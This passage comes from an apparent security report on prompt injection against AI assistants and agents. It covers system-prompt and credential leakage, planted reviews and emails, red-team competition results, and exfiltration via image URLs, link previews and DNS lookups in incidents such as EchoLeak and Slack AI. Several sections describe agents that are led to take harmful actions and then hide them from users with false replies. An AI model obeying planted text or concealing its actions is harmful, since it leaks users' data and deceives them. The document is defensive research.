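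The models that resisted had been tested heavily. After the agent stopped making progress on its own, the human researcher directed it through roughly 2,700 more conversations, which yielded one more flag, from Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose own flag was captured in the audit, and a stronger attacker might have captured more. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues therefore treat a failure to capture a flag as evidence only about the techniques they tried.

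The audit tried techniques one after another and dropped each model once a technique captured its flag, so later techniques were tested only on models that the earlier ones had failed on. This was an efficient way to count the models that would fail, but it makes the capture counts useless for ranking techniques. Suppose two techniques each work on 60 of 100 models, and 50 of those are the same. Whichever goes first gets credit for 60 captures, and the other gets 10.

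The same problem affects the headline figures on language. Of 300 captures, including four models released after the cut-off, 170 involved a language other than English and 119 involved French, which was the first language in the queue. A request to paraphrase the instructions in plain English captured another 67 models, but it was tried only on models that had withstood French, so nobody knows how many it would have captured from the full list. To compare techniques, the researchers would have had to try each one on every model several times.

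Exact matching also misses partial leaks. It counts Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro as not captured, even though the model's refusals can reveal part of the flag. When Zoppi Serpa and colleagues asked it to repeat lists of random three-character strings, it complied all 20 times. When they added three characters from the flag, it refused eight times out of 20, sometimes explaining that one item overlapped with confidential information. In the same test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused ten times out of 20, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused.

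An attacker can learn from such refusals which fragments are in the secret. At a refusal rate of 40%, five independent tries with a correct fragment would produce at least one refusal 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. The researchers did not reconstruct the flag this way, and finding the first fragment would take a long search, because there are 62³ = 238,328 possible strings of three characters. After finding one, the attacker would have only 62 candidates for each neighbouring character.

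The main reason for caution about real products is that the flag was a random string, labeled a secret code in the prompt with no indication of what it opened. A model might protect the string more carefully if it were labeled a database password, because safety training may cover credentials. It might also be less careful, because a model in a product often has a legitimate use for a credential, and an attacker can ask for work that includes it. One SaTML team asked for help with a login program that had a gap where the secret belonged, and the model often filled it in. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues didn't test meaningful secrets, so their capture rate could be too high or too low for real credentials.

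### Credentials in deployed prompts

Some developers put real secrets in their system prompts. In a blog post published during the SaTML competition, *Capture the Flag competitions on Large Language Models*, a participant had questioned whether anyone would do this. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, in which 1,064 of the 1,200 leaked their system prompts. About 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or roughly 17, contained access secrets such as API keys and private service addresses. One, from a popular travel planner, included a key for the Chinese mapping service Amap so that the model could request routes.

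The researchers confirmed leaks with the developers where they could. Otherwise, they required the same content to appear in at least seven of ten attempts, and two people then reviewed it. Some of these prompts could therefore be text that the model made up consistently. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions against disclosure. This shows that such instructions often fail, but measuring how much they help would require the same figure for the applications that didn't leak.

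An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to identify the account making it. Anyone who has the key can usually make requests as that account without going through the chatbot. With the travel planner's key, an attacker could use up the developer's allowance or run up a bill. A connection string can be worse because it typically contains a database's address, a username and a password. If the database accepts connections from outside the company, an attacker may be able to read or change everything that login can reach, including records the chatbot would never have shown.

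*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key in the context spreads into chat histories, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. Deleting the key from the prompt doesn't remove those copies, which an attacker can use until the developer revokes the key.

OWASP advises developers to move credentials into systems that the model does not directly access. For the travel planner, the model would output a tool call containing only a starting point and a destination. The backend would add the Amap key, send the request and return the route. Because the key would never enter the context, the replies would leak zero bits about it under the earlier formula, however many questions an attacker asked.

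Kenney and colleagues tested this design in a product from their own company, Corvic. Code in the product's sandbox could name a service but was not supposed to see its key. A request to GitHub succeeded, while searches of the sandbox's environment variables and common credential files found no key, and requests to other websites did not carry it. All 16 checks had the expected result. This small vendor test didn't include redirects or an attack on the destination service, but it shows that an agent can use a key without having access to it.

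The backend also has to keep the key out of tool results, because an error message that quotes the failed request would put the key back into the context. An attacker who can no longer steal the travel planner's key can still get the model to request thousands of routes, unless the backend limits them. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score several risks before and after the change, on a scale up to 25. The risk from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

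Larkfield can't hide its discount code completely, because some customers are supposed to receive it. The shop's server could instead check the courier's record and email a single-use code to the address on the order. The assistant would only start the check, so a customer who invented a lost parcel would also need the courier's record to show it as lost. A successful attack on the prompt would reveal no code.

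## Attacks delivered through emails, documents and web pages

Moving the discount code to the server stops customers from extracting it, but Larkfield's assistant still reads reviews by strangers. In an indirect injection, an attacker can put instructions in a review without ever opening the chat, and those instructions can affect a customer who has done nothing unusual.

The attacker gives up a good deal of control in return. The planted text has no effect until software retrieves it or a user opens it. Once in the context, it competes with the user's request. The reply then goes to the user, so the attacker often learns nothing from a failure. But one text can reach many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's published account of how it tested the model, gives the example of an email that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises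 it.

### A planted review at Larkfield

Otto, a fictional seller of waterproofing spray, wants the shop's assistant to recommend his product. He writes a mostly honest review of a popular tent and adds a sentence asking the assistant to end its answer by recommending the spray.

A customer asks whether the tent keeps out heavy rain. The software searches the reviews for the tent's name and "rain" and gives the model the three best matches. If the tent has 80 reviews, Otto's has to rank above 77 of them to be included. He can improve his chances by writing about rain, seams and storms, but a review stuffed with search terms will look odd to the shop's moderators. If a customer asks about the tent's weight instead, the search will probably return other reviews, so the model won't see Otto's sentence.

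If the search does return his review, the sentence arrives in a tool result, which has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy. A demand for a sonnet would clash with the customer's question, but a helpful answer about rain might recommend spray anyway, so that recommendation is harder to recognise as an attack. Mellafe Zuvic's paired tests on Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern, with only the crude demands failing every time.

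Otto can ask the assistant about rain himself and read the answer, but many indirect attackers, such as someone who emails a stranger, can't. If nothing happens, the assistant may never have opened the email, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have ignored the instruction, and each problem would need a different fix.

Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions a week, the search returns Otto's review for 5% of them, and the model follows his sentence 1% of the time. The expected number of successes is

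1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5 per week,

or one a fortnight, for as long as the review stays up. If Otto asked for a refund instead, the attack would also have to get past the backend. The version of the shop that checks permissions would reject the call in a customer's session.

In LLMail-Inject, a challenge that Microsoft helped to organise, players emailed a simulated user and tried to make the user's assistant send a message that the user had not requested. In some levels, the assistant saw the attacker's email only if a search retrieved it from the inbox, so a persuasive instruction could fail because it never reached the model.

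### Gray Swan's Arena

The security company Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The attacker's text was always in the model's context, so the competition tested only whether the model would act on the text, not whether it would retrieve it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. The three-week competition offered $40,000 in prizes.

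Eighteen scenarios used agents that call tools, 15 used coding agents, and eight used agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each began with an unfinished conversation between a user and an agent. The attacker wrote one passage that the agent read, such as an email, a code comment or the sidebar of a web page. In one scenario, which resembles Otto's attack, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The assistant reads existing reviews, one of which contains the attacker's text. The attacker wins if the assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user that it posted five stars.

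In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then wrote the user a final reply that showed no sign of compromise. Software checked the action, for example by comparing the tool call with the intended one. A second model scored the reply on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 out of 10. It ignored the agent's reasoning because users mostly see only the final response. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the software check, so concealment counted in at most 34.

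The published success rates, which exclude four pilot scenarios, range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the two conditions separately for four of the models. The last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the first percentage by the second.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Harmful actions whose reply also passed | Attempts that led to the harmful action |
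|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |

Opus 4.5 therefore took the harmful action about four times as often as its headline rate suggests. In most of those cases, its reply revealed the attack or failed to meet another criterion, such as the requirement to give the user a false explanation. An honest reply helps the user repair the damage, but only after the agent has acted. The last column is therefore the relevant one for a company worried about payments or deleted files.

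The success rate also varied by type of agent, at 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding agents, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these may have resembled the models' safety training more than the simulated tool results did. If so, a test in a simulated environment could make a model seem more vulnerable than it would be in a product.

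The players also knew more than real attackers usually would. They could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which tool call to trigger, and with which inputs. Someone attacking a stranger's inbox would first have to find out which tools the assistant had and perhaps the ID of a particular email. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off extra filters, and most of the models ran without reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text, not as a measure of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

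The rates are not an "upper bound" on what any attacker could achieve, because they are averages that include beginners' failures and practice runs, and players submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. Players could attack Opus 4.5 for a long time with little success, but they beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

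Some attacks needed little adaptation to the conversation. One participant wrote a template that presented the situation as a simulation and was made to look like its control panel. With minor changes, it produced 63 of the successful attacks that Gray Swan kept for further tests, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Inside knowledge matters less with such a template, though players still had to fill in the right action.

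Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker who gets no feedback from the target could therefore develop an attack on a resistant model and send it to an assistant whose model is unknown. But the replays used the same scenarios, so they don't show how well an attack would work in an unfamiliar inbox.

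An earlier month-long competition, described by Zou, Lin and colleagues in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected far more attacks. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their deployment policies, and more than 60,000, or about 3.3%, succeeded. The Arena's overall success rate was almost the same at 3.2%, but this is a coincidence, since the earlier contest did not require concealment.

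Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from their best attacks, and every agent they tested failed on it nearly 100% of the time. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on it because recent Claude models resisted almost everything in it. In both competitions, a model's general capability was at most weakly linked to its resistance to injection. In the Arena, the correlation was −0.31 across 13 models, which could easily be due to chance.

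### Success within several attempts

A rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can send another email tomorrow. Developers therefore also report success within k attempts, the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts works. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, this would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic published in July 2026, this gives 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or the 38% mentioned earlier. The reported figure is 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan benchmark that show the same pattern over more attempts.

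| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The reported figures are lower because the weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios. Suppose attacks on Sol work 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never work in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1%. In a vulnerable scenario, at least one of 15 attempts works about 90% of the time, so the success rate for 15 attempts across all scenarios is 0.22 × 0.90, or 20%. The real distribution is surely less simple, but this one reproduces both results.

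In this example, more attempts would hardly help the attacker in most scenarios, but a few more would almost guarantee success in the rest. A company that deploys one assistant has something close to one scenario, and it can't tell from the average whether that scenario is a vulnerable one. If Larkfield's assistant were in the vulnerable group, Otto would need about seven tries on average to succeed (1 / 0.14 ≈ 7).

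### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has held further competitions since the first Arena and built new benchmarks from the attacks. Anthropic's July results came from one of these benchmarks, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 5, at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, the attack success rate was 16.5% within 15 attempts.

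The edition in the September system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The rate for Opus 5 rose to 4.8% within 15 attempts, more than twice its July figure, so results from different editions are not comparable. Outside the Claude family, the lowest rate was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other models were between 24% and 53%.

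Gray Swan, not Anthropic, ran these tests. The Claude models ran without injection-specific safeguards, while other companies' models ran as their developers normally offer them, possibly with extra protection. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair to Anthropic's competitors, although Anthropic chose to publish it. The September edition also leaves out models that players had attacked in the competitions, because attackers tailor their texts to the model they are attacking, which would bias the results.

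A fixed set of attacks can't show how a model handles an attacker who adapts to it, so Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. A second version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with reasoning on and injection-specific safeguards off.

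| Test in the September system card | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, fixed attacks | 0.1% | 0.4% | not given |
| Coding, first version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browser, attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

The stronger version of Shade beat Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 of the 40 coding scenarios. On the benchmark's own coding scenarios, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.3% of cases within 15 attempts. Anthropic regards the Shade test as highly permissive because the attacker practised on the test scenarios themselves, and real attackers seldom know the target so well. But an attacker who installs the same public coding tool and practises on it would have some of that advantage. For a widely used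 product, the real risk probably lies between the two figures.

The filter that sends some of Fable 5.1's requests to Claude Opus 4.8 also weakened Fable 5.1's defenses in the coding tests, because the older model is more vulnerable to prompt injection. In the stronger Shade test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but this may overstate its resistance, because the filter may have sent the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

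In the July tests of Opus 5, which didn't include this handover, the first version of Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. In September, with the handover included, the figure was 2.68%. The September test is more realistic because customers use the whole product. A detector that checks tool results for injected instructions cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%.

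OpenAI's tests ranked its three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the less capable Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In Gray Swan's July benchmark, Sol was the safest of the three and Luna the least safe when attackers had up to 15 attempts. The gaps in OpenAI's results are small, and different environments and attacks could account for the reversal, so neither test alone is a safe basis for choosing among the three.

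OpenAI generated attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. Direct attacks from GPT-Red succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, far less often than the indirect attacks. One technique, in which the attacker imitates the model's own reasoning, worked over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. This technique also had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the Arena. It exploits the confusion between roles that Ye and colleagues measured, and OpenAI's result suggests that training can reduce that confusion without removing it.

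GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that ran a real vending machine in an OpenAI office, whereas most benchmark tool calls affect only a simulation. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red got Vendy to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

Developers have not agreed on what to measure. In spring 2026, the news site VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four of them. Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser in 31.5% of attempts before safeguards were applied. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks arriving through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3, and Meta reported how well its filters worked but not how well its models resisted attacks without them. The figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot be compared directly because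 the attackers, settings and units all differ.

After the July results, Schneier on Security commented that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The September figures fit the claim about specific cases well, since fixed attacks rarely work on the best models, though an attacker trained on the task still succeeds. The figures can't settle whether prevention is impossible in general, because even many successful attacks wouldn't prove that every possible defence must fail.

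### Passing an instruction from one agent to another

Some applications divide a job among several agents, and what one agent writes becomes part of the next one's context. That output can carry a planted instruction, so an attacker may reach an agent with a dangerous tool through one that has none.

The software company Botanica (2026) built a challenge around this for BlueHat Israel, a Microsoft security conference. Players had to make an astronomy kiosk run by several agents contact a restricted Moon Station. They chose constellations and a limit on how faint the displayed stars could be. One agent looked up the stars, a tutor agent summarised the results, and a reviewer agent checked the summary before showing it to the player.

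The tutor tended to point out when the stars' initials spelled a word. By combining searches, players could choose the initials. For example, searching Aquila with a magnitude limit of 0.8 shows only Altair, which supplies an A. Six such searches spelled HAZARD. The tutor put the word in its summary, and the reviewer took it as a reason to alert the Moon Station.

A filter on the player's message would have found only constellations and numbers. The dangerous text first appeared in the tutor's output, although the tutor had done its job correctly. Botanica attributes the weakness to the plain-text message between the agents, which the reviewer had to interpret with no indication that a player had influenced it.

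Larkfield would have the same problem if one agent summarised reviews and another, with access to `refund_order`, helped the staff. Suppose Otto's review asks for a refund on his own order. If the first agent leaves the request out of its summary, the attack ends there. If the summary mentions that Otto is due a refund, the second agent receives a plausible business message from the first, without the odd phrasing that might have revealed the attack.

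The handover can also give the text more authority. Otto's words reached the first agent in a tool result, which ranks lowest in the instruction hierarchy. If the shop's software passes the summary on as a user message, they reach the second agent with the authority of a staff member's request, and the server's permission check would let the refund through. Larkfield could avoid this particular attack by having the first agent return only a star rating and a yes or no on whether the tent leaks, since neither could contain Otto's request.

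## How private data leaves retrieval-augmented and tool-using systems

Otto could also use his planted text to steal data. Suppose Larkfield gives its assistant a tool for searching the shop's mailbox, which holds years of customers' emails, including their home addresses. The emails are not in the system prompt. The model receives a few at a time, so what it can leak depends on which ones the tool retrieves for a question.

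### Wrong permissions and planted text

Such a system can expose private data without any attack. A search tool ranks emails by how well they match the question, regardless of who is asking. If a customer called Lena asks why her parcel is late, the best matches may include another customer's complaint about a late parcel, and the assistant may quote it, including the address. As with refunds, the server can prevent this by using Lena's login session, here to limit the search to her own emails.

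A permission check also fails if the permissions are wrong. Microsoft says that Copilot, its assistant for office software, retrieves only what a user may already view. But People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, drawing on reporting by Fortune, explains that old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can let employees view more than their company intended. Few people would search through forgotten folders, but an assistant can search them all in seconds. The layoff plan in the headline comes from a TikTok comedy sketch, but Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, told Fortune that his company had seen many cases of agents giving employees important information they should not have had. Microsoft also fixed a bug that let Copilot summarise confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite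 data protection policies. These problems would occur even if the model ignored every planted instruction.

Planted text can cause a leak even when all the permissions are right. Suppose Larkfield's staff also use the assistant and may read every customer's email. Otto writes to the shop about a late parcel and adds an instruction for the assistant. When an employee called Ines asks which parcels are late, the search returns Otto's email along with several customers' complaints. Ines may read all of them, so a permission check blocks nothing. If the model follows Otto's instruction, it puts a customer's address somewhere Otto can collect it. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls this an LLM scope violation, in which untrusted text from outside an organisation directs the model to trusted data inside it.

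### The three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Ines's assistant has the first two, and it has all three if it can also send data to Otto.

Otto's theft fails if any of these three conditions is missing. If the assistant can't read customers' emails, Otto may get it to give Ines a false answer, but there are no addresses to steal. If it reads nothing written by outsiders, he has no way to instruct it. If there is no exfiltration channel, the model may show a customer's address to Ines, who could have read it anyway, but it can't send the address to Otto.

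Products often need the first two conditions to be useful, since an assistant can't answer email it can't read. Vendors therefore tend to work on the third. Willison lists cases going back to April 2023, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack, and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel used to send data out. Engineers can test whether a browser blocks an image from loading, but showing that a model will never follow a planted instruction is much harder. Willison is also suspicious of products marketed as able to detect injections, because catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

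Closing channels works only if the developer knows about all of them. MCP makes this harder because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. One tool might read a mailbox and another might post to a website, and neither tool's developer would know about the combination.

### Exfiltration channels and what closes them

Many channels carry data out in the addresses that software requests when it loads web pages and images. Each request includes the full address, which the server's owner can read in a log. Apart from the server's name, an address can contain almost any text. If Otto gets the model to write the address of an image on his server with a customer's postcode at the end, he receives the postcode as soon as any software tries to load the image, even if the image doesn't exist.

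| Channel | How the data leaves | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| A reply the attacker can read | The attacker asks the question, or the agent publishes the answer | Retrieve only what every reader of the answer may see |
| Link | The user clicks an address that contains the data | Remove links to unapproved sites from replies |
| Image | The user's browser loads it automatically | Allow images only from approved sites that don't forward requests |
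| Link preview | A chat service fetches the page to show its title | Turn off previews for the agent's messages |
| Provider's server | A search engine or document processor opens an address the model wrote | Apply the list of approved sites to those servers too |
| Domain-name lookup | The data is part of the server name that software looks up | Look up only approved names |
| Code sandbox | A program written by the model connects to another system | Block outgoing connections and access to shared storage |
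| Tool call | The agent sends an email or posts on a public page | Check the recipient and content in software, or have a person approve the call |

Some of these channels bypass the user's computer. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used hidden instructions in an email to make the agent find private data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the agent sent the request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have had no record of it. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

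An administrator who turns off one feature may leave another channel open. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which support tickets and internal documents reached an attacker's logs despite the organisation's controls on web search.

### A password in a feedback form

Invariant Labs' *Invariant Summer '24 CTF Challenge* (2024) describes an August 2024 CTF that tested this kind of theft on a small scale. An agent summarised customer feedback and posted the summary to a private Discord channel. One customer had carelessly included a six-character password in their feedback. Players could submit their own feedback, which the software added to the same table.

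In the practice level, players could read the summary, so they only had to get the agent to include the password. In the two scored levels, they couldn't read it and had to get the password out of the private channel. According to Invariant Labs' *Cracking the Code* (2024), players tried Discord commands and asked the agent to message them, without success. Many eventually realised that Discord fetches any URL in a message to create a preview. If the agent's summary included a URL that pointed to the player's server and contained the password, Discord sent the password to that server without anyone clicking the link.

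Discord behaved normally here, and the agent posted only to its intended channel, so a developer checking the agent's tool calls would have found one message to the right destination. That same month, Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, drew attention to data leaks through link previews and passed on Johann Rehberger's advice that applications that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages.

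In the hard level, the agent ran every six hours on everyone's feedback from the past day, so players also had to stop it from following their rivals' instructions. Some invented false passwords, like the decoys in the SaTML competition. Others submitted inappropriate content to make the model refuse the whole job. Many sent feedback just before and after a run, hoping to be last in one table and first in the next. One winner found it easier to let the agent write its summary and add something to it than to make it do a different task.

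Invariant Labs received 15,894 practice submissions, 2,230 at the easy level and 808 at the hard level. These figures count attempts, so they don't give an attack success rate. The hard level was realistic in some ways, because players had to wait for the agent to run and their text competed with other people's. But they knew there was a password, how long it was and which customer had posted it. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant would usually have to ask for whatever looked valuable.

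### Slack AI and EchoLeak

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's chat messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how, in August 2024, an attacker with an account in a company's workspace could use Slack AI to steal data from private channels. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel with no other members. When a user asked Slack AI for an API key they had stored in a private channel, the search returned both messages. Slack AI replied with a false error message and a link to log in again, whose address contained the key. If the user clicked the link, the attacker received the key.

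In the demonstration, the attack worked only if the user's question retrieved both the secret and the attacker's message, and the user then clicked the link. This supports a narrower claim than PromptArmor's statement that an attacker could steal anything in a private channel this way. The attack was hard to trace because the reply cited only the user's private channel as its source.

Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and explained that every member of a workspace can search public channels by design. This reply addressed permissions, but PromptArmor's complaint was about text planted in a channel that Slack AI was allowed to search. PromptArmor published its findings on August 20. Slack (2024) deployed a patch the same day and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack AI had also started searching uploaded files on August 14. PromptArmor thought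 an outsider could probably attack it through a document that an employee uploaded, but had not tested this.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security researchers found in January 2025, let an attacker steal data by sending an employee an email. The attacker didn't need an account, and the employee didn't have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it might retrieve the attacker's email along with private documents and put the most sensitive detail it found into the address of an image. Anything in Copilot's context was exposed, including earlier messages in the conversation and any emails, files or Teams chats it had retrieved.

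The attack got past several defences. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections, so the researchers worded their instructions as if addressing the employee and never mentioned an AI. The email covered many routine office subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it when answering a question. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but its filter missed links written in a less common format.

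The last obstacle was the browser's rules, which allowed images only from approved sites, most of which belonged to Microsoft. Ravia explains that the researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation. They then found a Teams service that would fetch any address it was given. The browser contacted Teams, as the rules allowed, and Teams sent the data to the attacker's server.

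Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Customers had nothing to install. Ravia says they couldn't have protected themselves before the fix, because no administrator setting would have stopped the attack. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

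Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. But Willison's list includes demonstrations against products two years earlier, and EchoLeak was also a demonstration. Ravia makes a more defensible claim, that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product to need no particular action from the user.

### The GitHub MCP server

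GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its MCP server gives an agent tools for reading and changing them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how these tools alone can meet all three conditions. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and an agent with the owner's permissions can read the owner's private repositories. The agent can also open a pull request (a proposed change) in a public repository, where everyone can read it.

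Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories, and planted instructions in an issue about the game. The account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the private repositories and created a public pull request that revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs did not report any theft from a real user.

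By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to approve each tool call. An attentive user could have stopped the attack when the agent asked to open a private repository during a task about a public one. But Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to approve all calls automatically.

A patch to the server could not fully solve the problem, because each tool worked as intended. Invariant Labs suggested letting an agent use only one repository per session. This would have prevented the theft, which required the agent to read one repository and write to another. That August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of the server's tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets and blocking any call that contained one, although most users can override the block. Scanning would help with an API key, which has a recognisable format, but would probably miss a salary or a relocation plan.

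In December 2025, GitHub introduced a lockdown mode and turned on content sanitisation for everyone. In public repositories, lockdown mode shows agents only items from people with permission to change the code. This would have kept the planted issue out of the agent's context, but it also keeps out legitimate bug reports from everyone else.

Lockdown mode itself then had a conventional bug in its permission check. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server could store the result of one user's check and reuse it for another user. A wrong result could let unsanitised text from untrusted outsiders reach the model, which is the exposure lockdown mode was meant to remove.

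### Disclosures in 2026

The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, used AI agents to write and test new attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on December 3. Each began with an email that got past Microsoft's injection defences, and could expose any emails, documents or financial information that the targeted employee could access. The attacks differed in how the data left Copilot (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*).

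| What Copilot produced | How the data left | Vulnerability | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image address | Bing fetched it and forwarded the data | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 |
| A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file | Microsoft's background systems opened an address in the file | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 |
| Python code | The code got around the sandbox's network restrictions | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 |

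The Bing attack resembled EchoLeak but used a different Microsoft service to relay the data. Bing was already among the approved image sources that Ravia listed in 2025. The other two attacks used features that create files and run code, so restricting which images a browser may load does not stop them. Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI security products, but three separate routes from the same starting point support it fairly strongly.

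Cato knew of no affected customers, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which calls ReLeak a campaign to steal data from victims, could suggest otherwise. The lack of known victims is only limited reassurance, because a theft through a provider's servers may leave little trace on the customer's side. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents with indirect prompt injection.

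SalesBleed, which Zenity disclosed in September 2026, started with the kind of public web form that Salesforce customers use to collect enquiries from potential buyers. Salesforce copies each enquiry into the company's sales records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes how an attacker could hide instructions in an enquiry and wait for an Agentforce agent to process it. In Zenity's demonstration, the agent retrieved company names and deal sizes, but an attacker could have requested anything the agent's record-search tool could reach.

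Salesforce filtered untrusted addresses out of the agent's output. Zenity got around the filter with domain-name lookups, which a computer normally makes to find a server before connecting to it. A lookup can reach a name server that the attacker runs, so data hidden in the domain name can leave even if the computer never opens a web page. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce fixed it on August 18 by closing the gap in its address filter. Infosecurity Magazine reports no thefts from real customers.

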